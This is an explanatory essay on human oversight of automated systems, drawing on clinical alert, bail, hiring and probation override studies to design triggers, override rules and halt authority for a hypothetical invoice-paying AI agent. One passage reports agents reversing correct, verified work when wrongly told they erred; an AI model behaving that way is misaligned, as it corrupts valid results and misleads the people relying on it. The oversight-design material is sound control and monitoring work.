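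People who dismiss most warnings can still usually be right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already removed unimportant alerts. Clinicians still accepted only 40%. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode the most, and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. Many of the remaining overrides exposed patients to real danger, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

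HealthExec's *Study* reports 157,483 alerts on about 2 million orders. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of the alerts, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 41,000 alerts.

Alert fatigue, the clinical counterpart of approval fatigue, probably explains some of this. In the kidney study, the 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while prescribers with fewer alerts overrode 70% on average. However, the prescribers with more alerts may have had different patients, so the comparison can't show that the number of alerts caused the difference.

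Clinical alerts are often wrong or trivial. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, an evidence review by the US government health research agency AHRQ, cites a survey of studies in which between 8% and 83% of alerts were relevant to the patient, with most results between 20% and 40%. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though its researchers had chosen alert types that doctors often overrode.

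Under the holding rule, a payment warning can be worth reviewing even if it is right only 2% of the time. This assumes the supervisor still checks properly after 49 false alarms in a row. The clinical record gives reason to doubt that she will, so the company should measure how many planted errors she catches rather than assume she catches 80%.

Reviewers also judge whether an override was "appropriate" after the fact, from records. Only 5 of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at whether patients were harmed. Inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm than appropriate ones.

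### What happened when hospitals cut alerts or made them more specific

Hospitals can often remove alerts without losing protection. AHRQ describes a study that compared two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that relied more on each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at catching real problems. A drug interaction warning, for example, is more useful if the software also uses the patient's laboratory results.

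In two other studies, hospitals removed or changed allergy alerts for penicillin and related antibiotics, and allergic reactions did not rise significantly. AHRQ rates this evidence as very weak. Severe reactions are rare, so a small increase would be easy to miss.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives stronger evidence. At different times, the units began using software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk. *Computerised Decision Support Alerts for High-Risk Drug Combinations* reports that patients received 12% fewer of these combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, after adjustment for differences between patients. Patients also had shorter stays, and staff monitored more of the remaining combinations properly. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts rather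 than cutting them.

Specific alerts need good data. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a trial of alerts for newer blood thinners in which 16 of 243 alerts were false because the patient's record was incomplete. The team also found two errors in the design or operation of the alerts and fixed them quickly. A new trigger may have similar faults, so someone should watch it closely in its first weeks.

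For the invoice company, a supplier's history serves the same purpose as a patient's record. If every payment over $10,000 triggered a warning, the office rent would trigger one each month. Limiting warnings to payments far above a supplier's usual total would avoid this and still flag a $10,000 bill from a florist.

### A block that clinicians could hardly bypass

If people dismiss so many warnings, a hospital might prefer a rule they can't dismiss. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested a nearly absolute rule in a randomised trial at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

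Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists already phoned any clinician who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing them. In August 2006, investigators randomly divided 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, into two groups.

The control group continued to get the pharmacists' calls. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason only seven times.

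The investigators counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the block, clinicians responded successfully to 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the control group. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though a clear difference remained at the end.

The block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, about one in 13 of the 52 patients in that group who had triggered an alert. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The investigators found no infections or clots caused by the delays, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six months.

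Penn Medicine reports that the same board had initially rejected the study because it was so sure the block would help that it doubted whether leaving the control group without it was ethical.

Nobody knows whether the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar note that finding out would require further review of the records of patients who received both drugs, to see how many bled. The ten-minute measure could not show this, because it counted a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed as a success. The board could see the four delays but not any bleeding that the block prevented.

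Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) also tested a milder alert in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to see either an ordinary passive alert or one that clinicians had to answer before continuing. These alerts warned about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers.

| | Antibiotic trial | Painkiller trial |
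|---|---|---|
| New measure | Order blocked, usually until the clinician phones a pharmacist | On-screen alert that requires a response |
| Comparison | Pharmacist phones the clinician | Passive on-screen alert |
| Desired response with the new measure | 57% | 25% |
| Desired response in the comparison group | 13.5% | 28% |

Requiring an answer on the screen made no detectable difference. The trials used different drugs and comparisons, so they don't isolate the effect of the phone call, but they suggest that an extra click adds little. Interruptions can still help in other settings. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, alerts that interrupt the clinician are the only kind with support from randomised trials.

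Some strict blocks work well. AHRQ cites a study in which software would not let clinicians start chemotherapy until they had screened the patient for hepatitis B, which the treatment can reactivate. Screening rose from 40.2% to 99.3%, and severe flare-ups of liver disease fell. Clinicians could satisfy this block by ordering a test and then go ahead with the treatment, whereas the warfarin block mostly made them choose between giving up the drug and making a phone call.

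Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard blocks very sparingly, where there is no alternative. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, he gives the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. People may also accept hard blocks more readily when they are rare. In a research review that TechTarget describes, one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of hard blocks to how seldom they encountered them.

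The invoice company could similarly reserve absolute blocks for actions that the agent never has a good reason to take, such as raising its own spending limit. Most suppliers who change banks are honest, so a supervisor should be able to lift a block on a payment to a changed account by phoning the supplier to confirm the change.

A block also needs its own time limit. The investigators looked for delayed treatments once a month, so a three-day delay could begin and end before they noticed it. The company could avoid this by adding the rule: "At 3 p.m. the supervisor reads the list of blocked payments and tells the treasurer about any that have waited more than four hours."

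### Asking people for their reasons

Many hospital systems ask clinicians to give a reason when they override an alert, usually from a menu. Poly and colleagues found that clinicians most often answered "will monitor" or said that the patient had tolerated the drug before. They also chose "other", sometimes without adding an explanation.

These entries record what the clinician selected, which may not be what she thought. A clinician who sees the same menu many times a day learns which option closes it fastest. If "will monitor" always closes the menu and nobody checks whether she monitored, she has little reason to read the list again. The research doesn't establish how many reasons people enter by rote, because the record looks the same whether or not the reason is sincere.

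AHRQ's list of recommended design features includes asking for reasons, but also fewer clicks and less typing. A designer can reconcile these by asking for reasons rarely, and by asking for facts that someone can verify. If a clinician chooses "Patient tolerated this before", the software could display the earlier prescription for the clinician to confirm. Choosing "Will monitor" could open an order for the blood test.

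At the invoice company, people would soon be typing "checked" or "OK" in a box marked "Reason for release". The screen could instead have fields for who confirmed the bank account, the phone number used and the time of the call. The ledger could compare that number with the one in the supplier's file, and the treasurer could call five suppliers a week to ask whether the conversation took place.

The company should require a reason for releasing a held payment but make it optional for holding one. If holding a payment took more typing than releasing it, a busy supervisor would have an incentive to release doubtful payments.

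Reasons also help improve the triggers. Poly and colleagues recommend starting with the types of alert that clinicians most often override appropriately. If most releases at the invoice company carry the same reason and the treasurer's calls confirm it, the trigger is catching a harmless pattern and the company should narrow it. In the eight studies of hospital practice that AHRQ discusses, a committee oversaw such changes, and in four the committee used data on how often alerts fired and how often clinicians overrode them.

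People may answer less honestly if they expect the record to count against them. Li and Zhao warn that a lasting record of failures with names attached can discourage the candour that makes it useful. The company could show the treasurer names when she checks a particular release, but leave them out of the monthly summary it uses to revise the triggers.

### What the FDA expects of software that gives advice

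The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support software as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which software the law exempts. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, contains the version of 29 January 2026, which replaced one issued three weeks earlier. Critics complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions the law did not require, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

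The guidance is non-binding and mainly concerns the makers of software, so it contains no list of occasions on which a doctor should disregard advice. But one condition for exemption is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she relies primarily on her own judgement. The FDA therefore recommends that developers tell her, in plain language:

- what information the software needs, and of what quality
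- how it reaches its recommendations, and on what data
- how well it performed in clinical studies, and for which patients its performance is untested or varies widely
- what is missing or unexpected in the data for this particular patient

A hospital could turn this into triggers for its own staff. One might be "If the software recommends a dose and the screen shows the patient's weight as missing, work out the dose yourself before ordering." Another might require a second opinion whenever the patient belongs to a group that the developer's studies left out.

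The FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from device regulation, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It also notes that automation bias gets worse when people have to hurry. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of a future heart attack or stroke may avoid device regulation, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours remains a device, so the FDA can still check it. Similarly, if the invoice company's payments leave faster than anyone can check them, the company has to rely on testing the agent beforehand and limiting what it can send.

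The prescribing experiment suggests that people may not review a recommendation even when they can. The FDA's condition gives clinicians the means to disagree, but a hospital still needs triggers that specify when they should review a recommendation.

### When the agent has already acted

The clinical evidence mostly concerns software that checks a person's decisions, whereas the invoice supervisor checks the software's decisions. If the supervisor ignores the agent, the payment goes out, but when a doctor ignores advice, nothing happens until she orders something. The FDA's exemption would not cover an agent that ordered drugs itself, because it applies only to software that supports a professional's judgement and does not replace it.

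The supervisor also starts with less knowledge than a doctor who sees an alert, since the doctor has usually met the patient and has a reason for the order in mind. The supervisor may never have heard of the supplier until a warning appears, so the warning should come with the purchase order, the payment history and the phone number on file.

Each trigger for an agent also needs instructions for both before and after the agent has acted, so that the supervisor doesn't have to improvise when time is short. For example, if a payment has not gone out, the supervisor holds it. If it has, she calls the bank to ask for its return and blocks further payments to the same account.

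### Three vague rules, rewritten

Li and Zhao recommend pairing each rule with a concrete case where it fails, ideally one that differs in only one way from a case where it works. That difference shows what the rule leaves out. The company can move the threshold if the rule already measures the right thing, but otherwise it has to measure something new.

"Escalate unusual payments" could become:

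> The bank portal holds a payment if it would bring this week's total to one bank account above both $9,000 and twice the supplier's highest weekly total in the past year. Within one hour, the supervisor phones the employee who placed the order and asks what the company bought and at what price. If the employee does not confirm the order by 4 p.m., the payment stays on hold and the treasurer decides.

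The totals come from the bank's records, so the rule doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Using a weekly total also catches a large bill split into small ones, and any new supplier that bills more than $9,000 triggers a call. But suppose a cleaning company that usually charges $10,000 a week stops sending cleaners and keeps sending invoices. The amounts look normal, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also hold nearly every regular payment. The business paying the invoices would have to check something else, such as whether the office manager has confirmed the week's cleaning.

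Forgers often try to hurry their victims, so the company may also have a rule such as "Be careful with urgent requests." A supervisor can't measure urgency, but she can measure how early a payment is:

> If the agent schedules a payment of more than $9,000 for a date more than five days before the purchase order's due date, the ledger holds it. Within two hours, the supervisor calls the person who asked for early payment, using a number already in the company's files. If nobody confirms the request, the payment waits until its due date and then goes through the usual checks.

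The purchasing department enters the due date, so a forger can't change it by printing "due today" on the invoice. The rule also catches an agent that pays early by mistake. It misses a forger who is willing to wait 30 days for the money, so the company also needs to check whether the supplier is genuine, whatever the payment date.

The policy might also contain the instruction "Stop the agent if it makes too many mistakes." Here the difficulty is the threshold. In the earlier example, one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and with the stricter warning sign the supervisor finds about two wrong payments every three days. If errors are independent, she will find two or more on about one working day in seven through chance alone, but four or more only about once a year. A threshold of two would therefore stop a normally functioning agent several times a month, while a threshold of four would rarely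 do so:

> If reviews find four wrong payments in one day, the supervisor must stop all of the agent's payments in the bank portal within five minutes of finding the fourth. She then asks the bank to recall any of the four that have gone out.

This trigger counts only the errors that somebody finds. Suppose a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the agent starts paying the subtotal without the tax. It underpays 300 small invoices by $20 each. None of the payments is large enough to trigger a review, so the day's count stays at zero until the supplier complains. The company could catch this sooner by having someone check 20 unflagged payments against the original invoices each afternoon and count any errors towards the four.

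## When human overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse

A trigger tells the supervisor when to look at a payment. She may then disagree with the agent, so the doctrine needs a rule for whose judgement prevails. Suppose the agent has matched a $12,000 invoice to a purchase order, and she thinks the price is too high. The company should let supervisors override freely if they are usually right in such cases, but if they are usually wrong, their overrides will add errors.

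Most of the evidence comes from studies of courts, probation offices and employers that give staff a score from a statistical tool and let them override it. In most of these studies, overrides made decisions worse on average, but a few people did better than the tool, and in one county many did.

### Bail judges who departed from an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm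 would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who releases few people will also see little misconduct, even if she chooses them badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the defendants one judge detained resembled some whom another released.

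The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of all the judges chose no better than chance.

Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six people, so *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence on what set them apart suggestive. The estimates also rely heavily on the near-random assignment of cases. Without it, the same data would be consistent with any share of the judges, from none to 98%, doing worse than the algorithm.

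The better judges had similar years of experience to the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants with similar scores. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out, such as a note that a defendant showed signs of mental illness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predicted more. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

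### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced a test for a low-skilled service job comparable to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant while a better-rated one went unhired.

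The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after the firms introduced the test. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Turnover mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

A manager may have had a good reason to pass over a green applicant. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. These green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones the manager had hired first, though this estimate was imprecise. When the manager had hired a red applicant first, yellow applicants hired later stayed about 12% longer than the red one, and green applicants about 14% longer. At the firms that recorded output, workers hired as exceptions were not noticeably more productive either.

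The main weakness is that the researchers could see who started work but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only because every green one had turned the job down would look as though she had ignored the test. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants.

### Officers who changed offenders' risk levels

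US federal probation officers use a tool that scores 15 factors and assigns each person they supervise to one of four risk levels. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers had changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards.

The researchers measured how well the levels distinguished people who were arrested again from those who were not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

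| Basis for the override | Accuracy of the original level | Accuracy of the changed level |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's discretion | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Policy on sex offences | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies, such as severe mental illness | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Officers had to write a full justification for each discretionary override and get a superior's approval, yet the predictions still got worse. The most common justification was substance abuse (25%), but the tool had already scored that, so officers who raised someone's level because of it were counting it twice.

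The policy on sex offences did the most damage. Officers moved 93% of the people it covered into the highest level, so the levels no longer distinguished between them. A badly drawn category can therefore do more harm than individual discretion. But new arrests for any offence may be the wrong way to judge this policy. If an officer fears an unlikely but terrible crime, close supervision can be justified, just as the invoice company should hold a large payment even if an error is unlikely.

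*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports similar results from Ontario. Officers there overrode the tool's risk level in 15.4% of cases. They raised the level in 94.1% of those overrides, and the changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

These studies count an officer's override as a mistake if she correctly identifies a dangerous man and then watches him so closely that he commits no crime. Cohen and colleagues argue that close supervision does not explain the apparent mistakes, because 15.0% of the people whose levels officers changed had a new arrest, whichever set of levels one uses. This does not answer the objection, since both figures describe the same people sorted in two ways and would match whatever the supervision achieved.

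*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) suggests that parole officers in Georgia reduced reoffending when they chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. The study used the random assignment of officers to examine 8,352 cases near the thresholds between supervision levels. About 55% of parolees given the stricter supervision had a new arrest within three years, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. Choosing more lenient supervision had no significant effect.

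This doesn't show that the officers chose the right people, since closer supervision might have helped anyone. Likewise, extra phone calls to suppliers may catch some bad invoices even if the supervisor can't tell which ones are bad.

### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human overrides comes from a software fault. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. If the risk was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

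For some time the software misread parts of families' records, often as zero, and displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers did in 11,802 cases. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into, compared with 15% of the others.

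Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

The call workers could draw on two sources that the tool lacked: the caller's account and the county's records, which showed the family's correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well.

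"Wrong" in this study means different from the score the tool should have displayed, though that score could also have been wrong about the child. Many of the errors were small, and they were not randomly assigned. The workers corrected individual cases but apparently did not identify the fault causing the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the screen had displayed the data behind each score, but might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the records.

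### Whether the supervisor knows something the agent doesn't

The screeners could read the correct history in cases where the tool had a zero, while probation officers often cited facts the tool had already counted. But extra facts are not enough to improve decisions, since all 62 bail judges received some and most used them badly.

The rules can therefore include two questions for anyone who wants to override the agent. Do they have a fact that the agent lacked or misread? Would that fact change the correct decision?

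| Supervisor's reason for not paying the $12,000 | Did the agent lack or misread it? | Does it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| "The price seems high." | No, it compared the price with the purchase order. | No |
| "The supplier was rude on the phone." | Yes | No |
| "The warehouse sent half the goods back this morning." | Yes, if nobody has recorded the return. | Yes |

A person with a decisive fact should also act on it fully. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advisers, describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people blended their own judgement with an algorithm's, relying on the algorithm too much when their own insight was better and too little when it was worse. If a supervisor knows that half the goods went back, she should pay $6,000, not a figure between that and the agent's $12,000.

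### Experiments that combined people with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 laboratory experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each compared a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

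Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments illustrates this with the same design, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
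| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers are least helpful on the tasks where a company has most reason to use an agent.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers, nearly all different from those in the first review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 figure rests on just 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

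Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests that the invoice company should not ask its supervisor to repeat the agent's matching. She could instead phone the supplier or ask the warehouse what arrived, to get facts the agent can't.

People who work with agents help mainly by guiding them, and rarely by doing the work themselves. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), researchers asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each task they had done with an agent. In 588 tasks, people got the work moving again 76% of the time. They most often added context or clarified the requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% of cases and took it over in 0.7%. These figures rely on participants' recollections,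 and the researchers did not measure how often an intervention was a mistake.

### How far the older results apply to agents

The bail algorithm added up points for things such as age and prior arrests, whereas an AI agent can read the contract, the emails and the delivery notes. An agent could also have read a transcript of the hotline calls, which would have removed part of the screeners' advantage. In the experiments on generative AI, the AI alone was significantly better than people at decision tasks. A supervisor who only rereads the same documents and forms her own opinion will therefore probably do worse against an agent than the judges did against a points system.

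However, the judges were predicting the future, which no one can check in advance. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such tasks from those whose answer people could in principle find out. For example, a supervisor can confirm with a phone call whether a bank account belongs to a supplier. The studies of judges and probation officers provide little evidence of how well people override after a check like that.

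A more capable agent can also be fooled when every document it can see comes from a forger. The supervisor's advantage is that she can check another source, for example by phoning the supplier. She may lose that advantage if the company lets the agent phone suppliers itself, so the company should review what only she can find out whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

Unlike a risk score, an agent reacts to being overruled. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents damage correct work when someone wrongly tells them they have made a mistake. The researchers tested a rule that an agent must find new, independently checkable evidence before it deletes or reverses work it has already verified. With two recent models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, the rule cut a summary score for this failure from 32.0 to 12.6 (lower is better).

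An invoice supervisor should fix a wrong payment in the ledger rather than tell the agent, "You got this supplier wrong," because the agent might then undo last month's correct payments too. An agent may reasonably ask for evidence before reversing its work, but when told to stop, it should always do so without asking for evidence first.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem goes beyond individual errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

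He argues that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, so a policy that relies on people to catch them leaves the mistakes in place. Yet the policy still makes a flawed algorithm look safe. Officials adopt a tool they might otherwise have rejected, and when it causes harm, the person overseeing it gets the blame.

Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

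Green finds a similar problem in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it cannot change a sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion does not make it accurate.

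He proposes that a government agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a less pessimistic reading of the evidence, describing it as mixed, and sets out the conditions under which oversight can be effective. The Allegheny workers are the obvious example of successful oversight. Green mentions them but thinks most of the evidence shows oversight failing, which is true for discretionary overrides.

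Green also concedes that better design might help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He lists written justifications and a superior's approval among the measures that deserve testing. The federal probation system used both, and its discretionary overrides still made predictions worse.

His argument applies less to halting a system. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. Someone who stops a faulty system until its owners repair it does not lend it legitimacy in the same way.

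A private company can adopt the demand for evidence, even though it has no public to approve its agent. Suppose its tests show that the agent accepts forged letters about new bank details, and a manager replies that the supervisor will catch them. The doctrine could include this rule: "Nobody may cite human review as the reason for accepting a known fault until a test shows that reviewers catch that fault." If the supervisor misses most of the forged letters in the test, the company has to fix the agent or stop using it for this work.

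### Requiring a fact the agent lacked

The company could write the two questions about information into a rule for payments that no mandatory trigger covers:

> To change or refuse a payment the agent has approved, the supervisor must record a fact the agent lacked or misread, and where she found it. If she has a doubt but no such fact, she may hold the payment until 4 p.m. while she looks for one. If she finds none, the payment goes out unless the treasurer refuses it.

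This would stop her from cutting the $12,000 invoice because the price seemed high. It would also show what information the agent lacks. If "goods returned" appears every week, the company should give the agent access to the warehouse records.

The probation officers' experience suggests that the rule is not enough on its own, because people can write down a reason without having new information. Software could help by checking whether the agent had already opened the document she cites. If it had, she would need to explain what the agent misread.

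An experienced clerk may also sense a forgery before she can say what is wrong with it. The temporary hold gives her time to find out, but she may not find the flaw in a clever forgery before the hold ends at 4 p.m. The company accepts that risk in exchange for fewer mistaken refusals. Very large payments should stay on hold by default until the treasurer decides.

The rule may also make agreement too easy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. Extra paperwork for disagreeing with the agent would give people another reason to agree, so the record should take seconds to fill in.

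### Limiting and reviewing discretionary overrides

A few judges were much better than the rest, so Angelova and colleagues argue that no single policy on discretion suits everyone. In principle, a company could give more freedom to supervisors with a good record and require the others to get a second opinion.

One person may take years to make enough overrides for the company to judge their accuracy. The bail judges made about 110 each on average. If a supervisor makes 20 and is right 12 times, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The company could instead pool the results by type of override. If it found that overrides citing a returned delivery were nearly always right and those citing a high price were mostly wrong, it could require the treasurer's approval only when an override cites a high price.

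A fixed limit on overrides, such as five a week, would be simpler but dangerous. The Allegheny workers had most reason to override the tool when it was broken, and a limit would have stopped them at that point. The company should treat a sudden rise in overrides as a reason to inspect the agent, and let people keep overriding it in the meantime.

Review can also lead people to follow the agent more often without making their decisions more accurate. A later study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A supervisor who knows that the treasurer examines only her overrides can easily avoid criticism by no longer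 overriding. The treasurer should also examine a random sample of the payments the supervisor let through, so that missing a bad payment counts against her as much as refusing a good one.

### Leaving halts out of these limits

The limits on overrides should not apply when someone halts the agent for safety. The override studies measured how well people replaced a tool's decision with their own, and none of them tested halts. A person who stops the agent doesn't need to know the right answer. If money starts going to suppliers nobody recognises, the supervisor may not know what has gone wrong, and requiring her to name the missing fact would delay her when speed matters most.

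A supervisor who can't justify refusing one payment could abuse the freedom to halt an agent by stopping all of them. Waiting can also do serious harm. A defendant whom a judge detains as a precaution may lose his job, and a family whose bank freezes its account may be unable to pay rent. When a halt like this harms other people, the doctrine needs a short deadline for reviewing it.

Most delayed invoices cost the company far less than a fraud, so it can let accounts staff halt the agent first and explain later: "Anyone on the accounts staff who suspects that the agent is causing harm may stop its payments without giving a reason. The treasurer reviews the halt within an hour."

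## Deciding who may order a halt, in what words and with what protection

The invoice company now lets anyone on the accounts staff stop the agent's payments without giving a reason. A warehouse clerk who notices that a supplier's goods never arrived is still not allowed to stop them. The rule also doesn't help at night if the accounts staff have gone home and the agent is still making payments. It doesn't specify how to word an order to stop either, so a supervisor could mean "Can we pause this?" as an order while a colleague takes it as a question.

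### Who may halt, who must, and who answers the phone

The broadest rule lets anyone present stop the machine, so the person closest to the trouble can act without losing time looking for permission. This works best when an untrained person can recognise the danger and stopping is safe. The main drawback is misuse. Perez cites a British train operator that counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

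A named supervisor is a better choice when stopping the machine can itself do damage, because she knows what depends on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the power to order one. This arrangement fails if the operator is away or doesn't believe the employee.

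A senior officer can judge how a halt would affect the whole company and can refuse an impatient colleague more easily than a clerk can. But senior officers often hear of a problem last and may be in a meeting when it happens, so they are better placed to decide whether a halt should continue than to start one.

The company can therefore let more people call for a small halt than a large one. Any employee could ask for a single payment to be blocked, since that disrupts little. Stopping all payments is more disruptive, so the company could limit that power to the accounts staff, who know how to do it and what it will delay. Only the treasurer or a deputy could allow payments to resume.

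If everyone is allowed to halt the agent, each person may wait for someone else to do it, so one person on each shift should have a duty to halt it when a mandatory trigger occurs. Even a duty may not be enough. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if their approach is unstable, but research that Perez cites found they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Where a trigger is simple enough for software to detect, the company could go further and have the bank portal apply the block itself.

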